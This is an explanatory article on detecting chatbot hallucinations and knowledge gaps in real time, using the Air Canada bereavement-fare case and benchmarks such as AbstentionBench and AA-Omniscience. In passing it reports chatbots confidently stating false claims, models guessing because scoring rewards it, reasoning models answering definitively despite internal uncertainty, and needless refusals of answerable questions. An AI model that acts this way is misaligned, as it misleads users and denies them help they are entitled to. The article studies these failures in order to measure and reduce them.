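# Detecting hallucinations and knowledge gaps in chatbot turns in real time

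## What counts as a hallucinated turn, and what counts as a knowledge gap

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes state as fact things that are false or that the documents behind the answer don't support. Researchers call this hallucination, and hallucination detection is the attempt to find it automatically, either in stored conversations or while the chatbot is still answering. Related research looks for knowledge gaps, which are questions whose answers the chatbot has no access to. Researchers usually judge one turn at a time, meaning one chatbot message read together with the conversation that led to it. A turn can contain several claims, each of which is true or false by itself.

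The Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an example. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares. A screenshot shows that the chatbot told him a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page of the website, which contradicted it by ruling out bereavement consideration once travel was complete. Moffatt booked the same day, applied for the refund six days later and did not get it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

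Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. A language model may have composed the sentence, or an employee may have typed it into a script years before. The record contains both the wrong answer and the correct rule, which is enough to try out the definitions.

### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot based on a language model can draw on its training and on a set of documents. In training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text that ends at some cutoff date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) explains that the resulting system produces plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component picks passages from the documents that seem relevant to the question, and the system adds them to the model's input. The model then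 writes an answer from the question, the passages and what it retains from training.

A knowledge gap can therefore arise because the documents lack the answer, the search misses it, or the model never learned it. Which of these matters depends on the question. A chatbot can name the capital of France from either its training or the retrieved passages. But an airline can change its refund rule in any week, so the chatbot should get that rule from the passages. If the search had missed the bereavement page, the chatbot would have had a knowledge gap even though the airline had published the rule.

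### False, or merely unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers two faults. A claim can be false, or it can lack support in the source the chatbot should have used. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, gives an example of each fault without the other. In one, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. In the other, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo. That was false by the end of 2024, but it was consistent with the model's training data.

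Bang and colleagues call only the Paris answer a hallucination and treat the Tokyo answer as a problem of factuality. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on plausible falsehoods, which would make the Tokyo answer the hallucination instead. Neither usage is wrong, but a reported "hallucination rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

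Air Canada's chatbot gave an answer that was both false and unsupported, if the bereavement page was its proper source. Either fault can occur without the other. If the airline had relaxed its rule that morning and not yet updated the page, a chatbot that repeated the page would have given a false but fully supported answer. If the search had returned only the baggage policy and the chatbot had still answered that refunds end once travel is complete, its answer would have been true but unsupported.

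Checking whether a turn's claims are supported is more practical than checking whether they are true, because it requires only the source, which the system often has at hand. Groundedness is the degree to which a turn's claims follow from a given set of sources. It is harder to check when the source is the training data itself, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

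Tests also differ in how many unsupported claims a turn can contain and still pass. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, had annotators label about 12,000 dialogue turns, and a turn failed if it made even one claim that the evidence didn't support, whether or not the claim was true. The Air Canada turn fails by this rule, although its opening claim, that the airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family, was correct. Other tests are less strict. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, score long encyclopedic answers with a measure that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, counted up to 32. They treat an answer as an error only if it scores below 0.5, so an answer with 32 supported claims and eight unsupported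 ones would pass with a score of about 0.89.

### Knowledge and answer

The table sorts turns into six cases by whether the chatbot had the knowledge and what it did. "Missing" means the system as a whole lacked the knowledge, and the examples reuse the bereavement rule.

| Case | Knowledge | Example | Gap flag? | Hallucination flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Available | "No refund after travel", from the right page | No | No |
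| Error despite knowledge | Available | "Apply within 90 days", with the right page in the input | No | Yes |
| Needless refusal | Available | "I can't help with that", with the right page in the input | No | No |
| Lucky guess | Missing | "No refund after travel", with no relevant page | Yes | Only in the unsupported sense |
| Invention that fills a gap | Missing | "Apply within 90 days", with no relevant page | Yes | Yes |
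| Honest "I don't know" | Missing | "I have no information on that rule" | Yes | No |

The same knowledge gap can lead one model to decline and another to invent an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented bacterial species, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown ones. Across 11,399 attempts, the models declined 66% of the time and assigned the species to a knowledge group 33.6% of the time. The rate of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. A detector that found every gap would have flagged all 200 names for every model, so it could not have distinguished the model that invented the fewest answers from the one that invented the most.

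Lucky guesses are harder to count because they look like knowledge. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved passages did not contain enough information to answer them. Some of these answers were right by chance, as with yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess is right half the time. The researchers believe most came from knowledge gained in training, which would mean the system often already had the information missing from the passages. Some scoring schemes do not try to separate guesses from knowledge. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts any correct answer as known, even when an earlier test had put the question outside the model's knowledge.

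Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, keep the correct answers visible. They put 3,000 questions to each model, about fabricated entities, events after the training cutoff, very obscure facts, and values absent from a supplied document. If CC is the number of unhedged correct answers, CW the number of unhedged wrong ones and n the total, they compute

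- restraint = 1 − (CC + CW)/n
- avoidance of false assertion = 1 − CW/n

The two scores differ by exactly CC/n, the share of questions that the model answered correctly and without hedging when the benchmark expected it not to know the answer. Not all of these correct answers are luck, since an obscure fact may still have been in the training data. The overall honesty score, which also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all of those models did very well at finding an answer in a text they were given, so differences in basic ability do not explain the range.

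Errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge have the least to do with knowledge gaps. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) isolated these errors by asking a model the same trivia question six times. If all six answers were right, they assumed the model knew the answer, then changed the wording around the question and asked again. Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong. The higher rates came from prompts that already contained false answers, but 4–12% of answers were wrong even when the prompt added a request for factual and precise answers and one worked example. One model said Greenland's national animal was the polar bear under the original prompt and the Arctic fox under the new one. These were small models from 2024, so the rates will not carry over to current models, but the distinction between lacking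 knowledge and making an error despite it should.

Retrieval can apparently cause a model to refuse questions it could have answered, and also to answer questions it should have declined. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when every retrieved passage was irrelevant, models tended to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. Joren and colleagues found that abstention (declining to answer) fell when they added passages, from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These findings seem to conflict, probably because the two teams counted different things. Zhou and colleagues looked at how useless passages affected questions within the model's knowledge, while Joren and colleagues counted all questions, with passages of mixed quality.

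A gap flag and a hallucination flag identify different problems and call for different repairs. A gap flag is a reason for the operator to add a document, fix the search or pass the user to a person, while a hallucination flag is a reason to hold back or correct the particular turn. Simhi and colleagues found some direct evidence that these repairs do not substitute for each other. Instructing a model to answer factually, whatever the problems in the surrounding text, corrected 9–51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of those that came from missing knowledge. In the Air Canada case, checking whether the website contained the answer would have raised no alarm, because it did, but comparing the turn with the linked page would have caught the error. Neither flag catches a needless refusal or a turn that departs from a required procedure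 while making only true claims.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why models often guess instead of declining when they lack an answer, comparing them to students in an exam. Some of these errors originate in the initial training on text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but not arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. Later training could teach the model to decline, but most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, while declining scores zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected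 score of a guess becomes p − L(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is one half for a penalty of one point and three quarters for a penalty of three.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, shows that accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. Such rankings put pressure on developers to build models that guess instead of abstaining, but they don't determine how often a given model guesses. The spread from 0.5% to 92% on the invented bacteria suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal.

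### When the check runs

Detectors, meaning methods that score a turn or a claim for its risk of hallucination, also differ in when they run. An offline metric works on stored conversations or test sets, after the user has received the answer. It can take hours and use human annotators. It can also compare the answer with an ideal one written in advance, as *Meta-evaluation of Conversational Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Zhou and Wilson, 2021) notes. A live detector usually has no such reference and must rely on the question, the documents and the turn, and in some systems the model's internal state.

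A live check can start once the turn is on the screen. The chatbot can then add a warning or a correction, which helps if it arrives before the user acts. Moffatt booked on the day of the chat, so a correction would have had to arrive within hours at most. Air Canada's correction came from an offline finding nearly three months later, on 8 February 2023, when an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot.

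The remaining option is to check before or during delivery, by briefly holding back the finished turn or by scoring it as the model writes. Only this can prevent the user from ever seeing a false claim, but it delays the response and withholds some correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple version in which the model writes two answers, compares them, and delivers the first only if they agree. With GPT-5 on SimpleQA, correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that wrong ones fell from 44% to 14%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. A real-time metric is any check that finishes soon enough to change or mark the turn while the user is still reading it.

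### Scoring a detector

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 turns, of which 20 contain a false claim, and a detector flags 24 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated turns | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Other turns | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of bad turns that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of good turns that it flags by mistake, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged turns that are bad, here 16 of 24, or 67%, so someone reviewing the flags will find that one in three is a false alarm. Precision drops when bad turns are rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

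Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a turn is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC (area under the curve, often written AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random bad turn scores higher than a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 bad and 80 good turns in the table form 1,600 pairs of one bad and one good turn. If the detector gave only a yes or a no, the bad turn would score higher in 1,152 pairs (16 × 72), the same in 416 and lower in 32. If each tie counts as half a pair, the AUC is 1,360/1,600, or 0.85.

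All four numbers depend on what counts as "bad". Suppose that in 12 of the 20 hallucinated turns the chatbot invented something to fill a knowledge gap, and in the other eight it made an error despite having the knowledge. Suppose also that the 80 other turns include ten honest "I don't know" answers and three lucky guesses. The chatbot then faced 25 gaps. A detector that flagged exactly the 20 false turns would have perfect recall and precision for hallucination in the sense of a false statement. As a gap detector, it would find 12 of the 25 gaps, a recall of 48%, and eight of its 20 flags would be wrong.

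## Detecting that the answer is missing

A hallucination detector misses knowledge gaps when the chatbot says "I don't know" or guesses correctly, so finding them requires separate methods. Some examine only the question and the documents, so they can run before the chatbot replies. Others examine the replies or test the model in advance on questions it probably can't answer.

Gaps in the documents, the search and the model's training leave different evidence and need different repairs.

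| Where the answer is missing | Example | What can reveal it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documents | The airline never published its bereavement rule | Searches in several wordings find nothing, and the person who maintains the documents confirms it | Write the page |
| The retrieved passages | The rule is on the website, but the search returned the baggage policy | The passages lack the answer, but a search of the full index finds it | Fix the search or the index |
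| The model's training | The rule changed after the training cutoff | The model declines or answers wrongly when it has no documents | Supply the fact through retrieval, or change the model |

A transcript rarely shows which of these happened, because any of them could lead to the reply "I have no information on that rule." For cases where the operator knows the answer exists, WebChatAgent's *How to find and fix chatbot knowledge gaps* (2026), a guide to a commercial chatbot product, recommends searching the indexed content for the exact fact, then checking whether the system read the page in properly and filed it under the right category. If the fact turns up, the problem was the chatbot's search rather than the documents.

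### Counting refusals

The easiest way to measure knowledge gaps is to count fallback replies, such as "I have no information about that". WebChatAgent stores users' questions with the chatbot's reply and a short summary of the context, and labels some of them "No Information". In its example, a user asks about a fictional company's warranty policy for 2028, which is not in the company's documents. The chatbot replies that it has no information, and the question appears in the operator's list. HeiChat's *AI Knowledge Gap Detection* (2026) describes a similar feature that checks after each conversation whether the chatbot had enough knowledge to answer with confidence, and records the questions where it did not.

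Both products turn these records into a report for the people who maintain the documents. HeiChat shows how often each gap has come up and lets the operator sort by that number. Raw counts can understate a gap when users phrase the same question differently. In WebChatAgent's example, "refund", "money back" and "cancel my annual plan" could appear as three minor gaps when they are one important one. In its guide, WebChatAgent advises maintainers to merge such variants before ranking the gaps, and to rank by business impact and legal or safety risk as well as frequency, since one dangerous gap can matter more than fifty harmless ones.

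The two products differ in when they treat a gap as closed. HeiChat marks it as resolved as soon as someone adds new knowledge from the gap's page. According to WebChatAgent's guide, the maintainer should update the official source, wait until the system has indexed it, and then ask the chatbot the original question again, along with two rewordings. WebChatAgent's procedure gives better evidence that the gap is fixed, because the chatbot can't use new text that its search doesn't find.

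Counting refusals can find only the gaps the chatbot admits to. In the test on invented bacterial species, one model made up an answer 92% of the time, so counting its refusals would have found at most 8% of the gaps. An operator who switched to that model would see fewer reported gaps and might mistake this for an improvement. The count also includes needless refusals.

### Whether the retrieved text is enough

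Search components typically score each passage by how closely it matches the question. If even the best passage scores low, the documents may not cover the topic, and the system can flag the turn before the model answers. A high score is much weaker evidence that the answer is there. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room that, according to a popular story, gave the "404 Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains the error's meaning and usual causes is very relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

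Joren and colleagues ask whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, rather than whether it is relevant. They define a set of passages as sufficient context for a question if there is at least one plausible answer given the information in the passages. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, such as a place when the question is about someone's birthplace. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in and the text places Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

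The definition doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, so a live system can apply it. Joren and colleagues tested how well an LLM judge does this on 115 pairs of questions and passages that people had labelled by hand, many of them deliberately hard. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label on 93% of the pairs, and on 87% without the example. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the passage matched the human label on 81%, but a live system can't run that check because it doesn't have the correct answer. With only 115 pairs, the judge's true accuracy on such material could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. It might also differ on an airline's policy pages, since the pairs came from public question-answering benchmarks.

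Insufficient text is common even in standard tests. Musique is a benchmark of questions that require combining several facts, and the judge found the 20 passages supplied with each question insufficient for 55.4% of the questions that Joren and colleagues sampled. Models often answered such questions wrongly instead of declining. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions when it had no passages and to 66.1% when the passages were insufficient. The higher figure appears to cover only the questions with insufficient passages, and these may be harder, so the passages may not explain the whole rise. The rise is still a strong reason to check the passages before the model starts writing.

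Models in the study often answered correctly from insufficient text, so a rule that made the chatbot decline whenever the text was insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues used a small statistical model to combine the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10% for the models they tried. The gain was uneven, and for Gemma on Musique the best weight for the sufficiency label was zero, meaning the label added nothing to the model's own confidence.

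A system can also respond to insufficient text by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks for a patient's discharge medications, dietary restrictions and any allergic reactions during the stay. The first search finds the medications and dietary restrictions. A checking component compares the request with the retrieved passages and a draft answer, flags the missing allergy information, and suggests a search for "rashes" or "adverse events". The second search finds the allergy information in files the first search missed.

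This loop helps separate the two kinds of document gap while the user waits. If a reworded search finds the answer, the original search was at fault, and if several fail, the documents probably lack it. The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on FramesQA, a set of 824 multi-step questions, even though it first had to choose the right one of four document collections. But a gap report depends on how often the system rightly concludes that an answer is absent, which this figure doesn't measure.

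### Scoring the turn and choosing a repair

Some measures score how well each turn serves the user and treat missing knowledge as one cause of a low score. Gupta, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Answerability*, developed one for a chatbot on the Indian shopping site Flipkart that answers questions about products. Human labellers sort each reply into one of seven categories, which carry these scores:

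- −1 for a reply of poor relevance
- 0 for no answer or a transfer to a human agent
- 0.5 for a relevant but unhelpful reply
- 1 for a relevant and helpful reply

The chatbot's answerability is its average score over all replies. If a customer asks for women's Reebok shoes in size 10 and the shop has none, "No, we don't have them" is correct but scores only 0.5. To score the full point, the chatbot would also have to suggest an alternative, such as a similar shoe from another brand.

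For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues estimate the average from the performance of the chatbot's parts. Let ρ be the share of questions whose answer is in the product data, C the share of those that the chatbot answers correctly, h the share of its correct answers that help the customer, and F the share of the remaining questions that it answers anyway. With their scores filled in, the formula becomes

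A = ρ[Ch + 0.5C(1 − h) − (1 − C)] − (1 − ρ)F

The last term is the loss from invented answers, and it is zero if the chatbot always declines when the data lack the answer. Suppose C is 0.8, h is 0.5 and F is 0.2. If half the answers are in the data, A is 0.10. If the shop adds enough product data to raise that share to 60%, A rises to 0.16 with no change to the software.

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar calculation for their whole chatbot in the mobile phone category. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifted the predicted score from 0.3256 to 0.3467, while an equal improvement in the chatbot's precision in recognising subjective questions lifted it only to 0.3324. These predictions come from a simplified formula, not a live trial, but an operator could use the same method to compare the value of filling gaps with the value of better software. The average score alone can't locate the gaps, because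 a chatbot that declined every question would score zero, and so would one that gave as many irrelevant replies as helpful ones.

In *Actionable conversational quality indicators for improving task-oriented dialog systems*, Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2024) link the diagnosis more directly to a repair. They worked at LivePerson, which supplies customer-service chatbots, and interviewed the people who maintain the chatbots about the fixes they use. Three annotators then gave each turn in 1,051 conversations a label, such as "Does Not Understand" or "Unable to Resolve", and a running quality score from 1 to 5. Each label comes with a list of suitable repairs, and a drop in the score indicates that one may be needed.

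The labels alone were not enough, because the same behaviour can be good or bad. Asking the user to confirm something usually raised the quality score the first time but could lower it once the chatbot had asked more than six times. "Unable to Resolve" was a good sign when the chatbot correctly recognised that a request was beyond its scope.

A classifier trained on these labels did well on common ones and poorly on some that matter for gaps. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 at best, averaged 0.79 when labels were weighted by frequency and 0.57 when they were weighted equally. For "Does Not Understand", which usually accompanied a drop in quality, it was 0.51. Higgins and colleagues calculate that perfect labels and scores would cut the repairs a maintainer has to consider at each turn by 81%, from about 29 to about five. That reduction is an upper limit, since the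 actual classifier was far from perfect.

The classifier uses only the conversation, so it can't distinguish a missing page from a failed search. Some failures come from a lack of access to a system rather than from documents. For example, a chatbot may recognise a request to move an appointment but be unable to carry it out without access to the calendar.

### Hard cases

A fluent answer can hide a knowledge gap. If Air Canada's search had returned only the baggage policy and the chatbot had still promised a refund within 90 days, the turn would not have been counted as a refusal. Human labellers might even have given it full marks for answerability, since the reply was relevant and would have seemed helpful to anyone who didn't know the rule. A sufficiency check would probably have flagged it, because the baggage policy contains no plausible answer to a question about bereavement fares.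 Comparing the finished answer with the retrieved passages would also have shown that they didn't support it.

When a user asks an airline's chatbot for a cake recipe, a sufficiency check correctly finds that the documents lack the answer, but nobody should add one to them. Searching further only wastes time. The system needs a separate rule for which topics it covers, or a person who removes such questions from the gap report. WebChatAgent leaves this to the reviewer, and according to its guide, a deliberate non-answer can be the right outcome.

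Outdated pages are harder to catch because they pass nearly every test. The United States has required labels for nine food allergens since sesame joined the list in 2023. A 2022 page that lists eight would closely match a question about the number of allergens and lead to a fluent wrong answer. It would also count as sufficient, because Joren and colleagues deliberately allow sufficient text to contain an incorrect answer. The sufficiency check could help if the search returned both the old page and a new one, since contradictory text is insufficient unless something in it resolves the contradiction. If only the old page exists, the system has to rely on dates and people, and WebChatAgent's guide suggests giving each source an owner and an effective date.

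Questions with a false premise can trigger a gap flag when nothing is missing. Suppose a user who has already travelled asks where to send a bereavement refund form, but the airline doesn't accept such requests after travel. The bereavement page has enough information for the chatbot to correct the user, but it gives no address, so it is insufficient under a strict reading of the definition. A maintainer who trusted the flag would look for an address that doesn't exist. Joren and colleagues excluded false-premise questions from their analysis of FreshQA, one of their three main datasets, so their findings on it don't show how a sufficiency check would handle such questions.

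### Testing whether a model declines

Offline tests can show how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, before anyone builds a chatbot on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern facts that changed after the model's training. Others leave out essential information, as when a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give when the vet prescribed a dose per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. In that case the chatbot should ask the user, who has the missing information, rather than retrieve another document. The researchers also made mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting their background.

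The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. A reply that points out a false premise or asks for clarification counts as abstaining. An LLM judge decided whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better.

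Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average in the two models compared with their original versions. Those models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable even when their answers don't. AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 and earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Its range of questions is still useful because a model can do well on one kind and badly on another.

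Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, focus on gaps in what the model learned. Their test, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model gets no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The hallucination rate, in the sense of false answers, is then

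wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

If no answers are partly correct, this is simply wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, which can produce surprising rankings. Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
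| Model B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 20/50 = 40% |

Model A is more accurate and gives fewer wrong answers, but it has a higher hallucination rate because the rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, not how often users see a false one.

Among real models, too, higher accuracy can come with a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. But the newer model's hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. In this case, the more accurate model also gave slightly more wrong answers overall, about 24 per 100 questions compared with 22.

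Jackson and colleagues therefore rank models by a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is equivalent to the one-point penalty for wrong answers described earlier, and it removes the reward for wild guessing. But a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. None of the models tested came close to declining every question.

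Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the newest scores. Its October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate near 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they don't answer correctly.

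For a chatbot with good search, a low hallucination rate may matter more than high accuracy. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge that reliably decline to answer when they lack it could suit systems with search tools, because the system can look up the missing facts. The test gives models no documents, so it can't show whether they would still decline after a search returned a relevant page without the answer.

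## Checking a turn against documents or the web

After a chatbot writes an answer, a detector can compare it with the retrieved passages, the operator's other documents or the web. This can reveal invented answers and errors the chatbot made even though the right page was in its input.

### What it means for a source to support a claim

A source supports a claim if a careful reader who trusted the source would have to accept the claim, and contradicts it if that reader would have to reject it. If the reader couldn't decide either way, the source doesn't cover the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar test. The checker puts "according to" and the name of the source in front of the claim, then judges whether an ordinary listener would affirm the result with a chosen level of confidence.

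A source can support a claim without stating it in the same words. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to add the times and know that the three films make up the trilogy.

Even trained people find such judgements hard. For the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled each sentence of an answer by comparing it with the source. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time. So when a detector disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong.

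### The refund answer, claim by claim

A detector checks a whole turn by splitting it into claims, finding evidence for each one, labeling each as supported, contradicted or not covered, and calculating the share of claims that are supported. The table below lists the six claims in the two sentences that the Civil Resolution Tribunal quotes from the Air Canada chatbot's turn.

The only part of the linked page that the tribunal reports is the rule against requests after travel. For this example, suppose the page also describes the reduced fares correctly and mentions neither a deadline nor a form.

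| Claim in the turn | Evidence on the page | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | It describes these fares | Supported |
| It also offers them when a death is imminent | It describes these fares | Supported |
| Someone who must travel immediately can apply after buying a ticket | Nothing about applying between purchase and travel | Not covered |
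| Someone who has already travelled can apply | No requests after travel | Contradicted |
| The deadline for applying is 90 days after the ticket's issue | No deadline | Not covered |
| Passengers apply with the Ticket Refund Application form | No form | Not covered |

The page supports two of six claims, or 33%. If the detector had treated the first two claims as one, the share would have been one in five, or 20%, for the same text. The share also gives every claim equal weight. If the chatbot had added ten correct claims about baggage, the share would have risen to 12 of 16, or 75%, while the claim that misled Moffatt stayed in the turn. For a live chatbot that gives advice about money, flagging any turn with a contradicted claim is safer than waiting for a low share.

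Language models now split text into claims fairly reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. For example, a checker can't verify "The deadline is 90 days" without knowing what the deadline is for. Some sentences are also ambiguous even in context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, a splitting method that identifies such sentences. The original text implied 99% of the claims Claimify extracted.

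Splitting helps most when sentences are complicated. In tests for *CREDENCE* (2026), it raised fact-checking accuracy by 25.8 percentage points on complex scientific claims, but by only 0.2 points on a dataset whose claims were already simple. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable label, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy. One reason is that errors accumulate. A detector that labels each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get all six refund claims right only 74% of the time.

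### Long answers and web searches

Claim-by-claim checking of chatbot answers became common after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies. They asked language models to write about people who had Wikipedia pages, split each answer into short statements of one fact each, and checked these against Wikipedia. If an answer y contains n(y) facts, of which the source supports s(y), its score is

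f(y) = s(y)/n(y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it answers, so abstentions don't count. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%, with about 35 facts per answer. The score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less.

Min and colleagues assume that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well. A company's help pages may not, especially if old and new versions of a rule are both online.

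Human checking cost about $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact. Its estimate of a model's overall score was off by less than 2%. But *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best version still misjudged 13% of individual claims. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average, so the method is better suited to comparing models than to warning a user about a particular sentence.

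SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to the open web by using Google Search to find evidence. The extra searches are expensive, so *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's procedure but uses Wikipedia instead. Its counts of supported claims correlated strongly with SAFE's (0.93), and its counts of unsupported claims somewhat less strongly (0.82).

Developers mostly run web checks offline because the work grows with the number of claims. If the detector checks each fact separately, an answer with 35 facts needs at least 35 searches and 35 judgements. The detector can run many of these at once, but the operator still pays for all of them. A benchmark such as *HalluHard* (2026) can check claims against their cited references because no user is waiting.

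WikiChat is an exception, since it checks claims before the user sees them. It writes a draft, splits it into self-contained claims, looks for evidence on Wikipedia, and keeps only the claims that the evidence supports. It then combines these with other facts from its search to write the reply. With GPT-4, 97.3% of its claims in simulated conversations were accurate. The full seven-stage process was slow and expensive, so Semnani and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate it. The small model replied 3.2 times as fast, but only 91.1% of its claims were accurate.

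### Faster checks against retrieved text

A chatbot that uses retrieval already has passages to compare with its answer, so the detector can skip the search. Researchers often test such detectors on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models. People marked unsupported words in these answers as hallucinations, and 35% of the 2,700 answers reserved for testing contain at least one.

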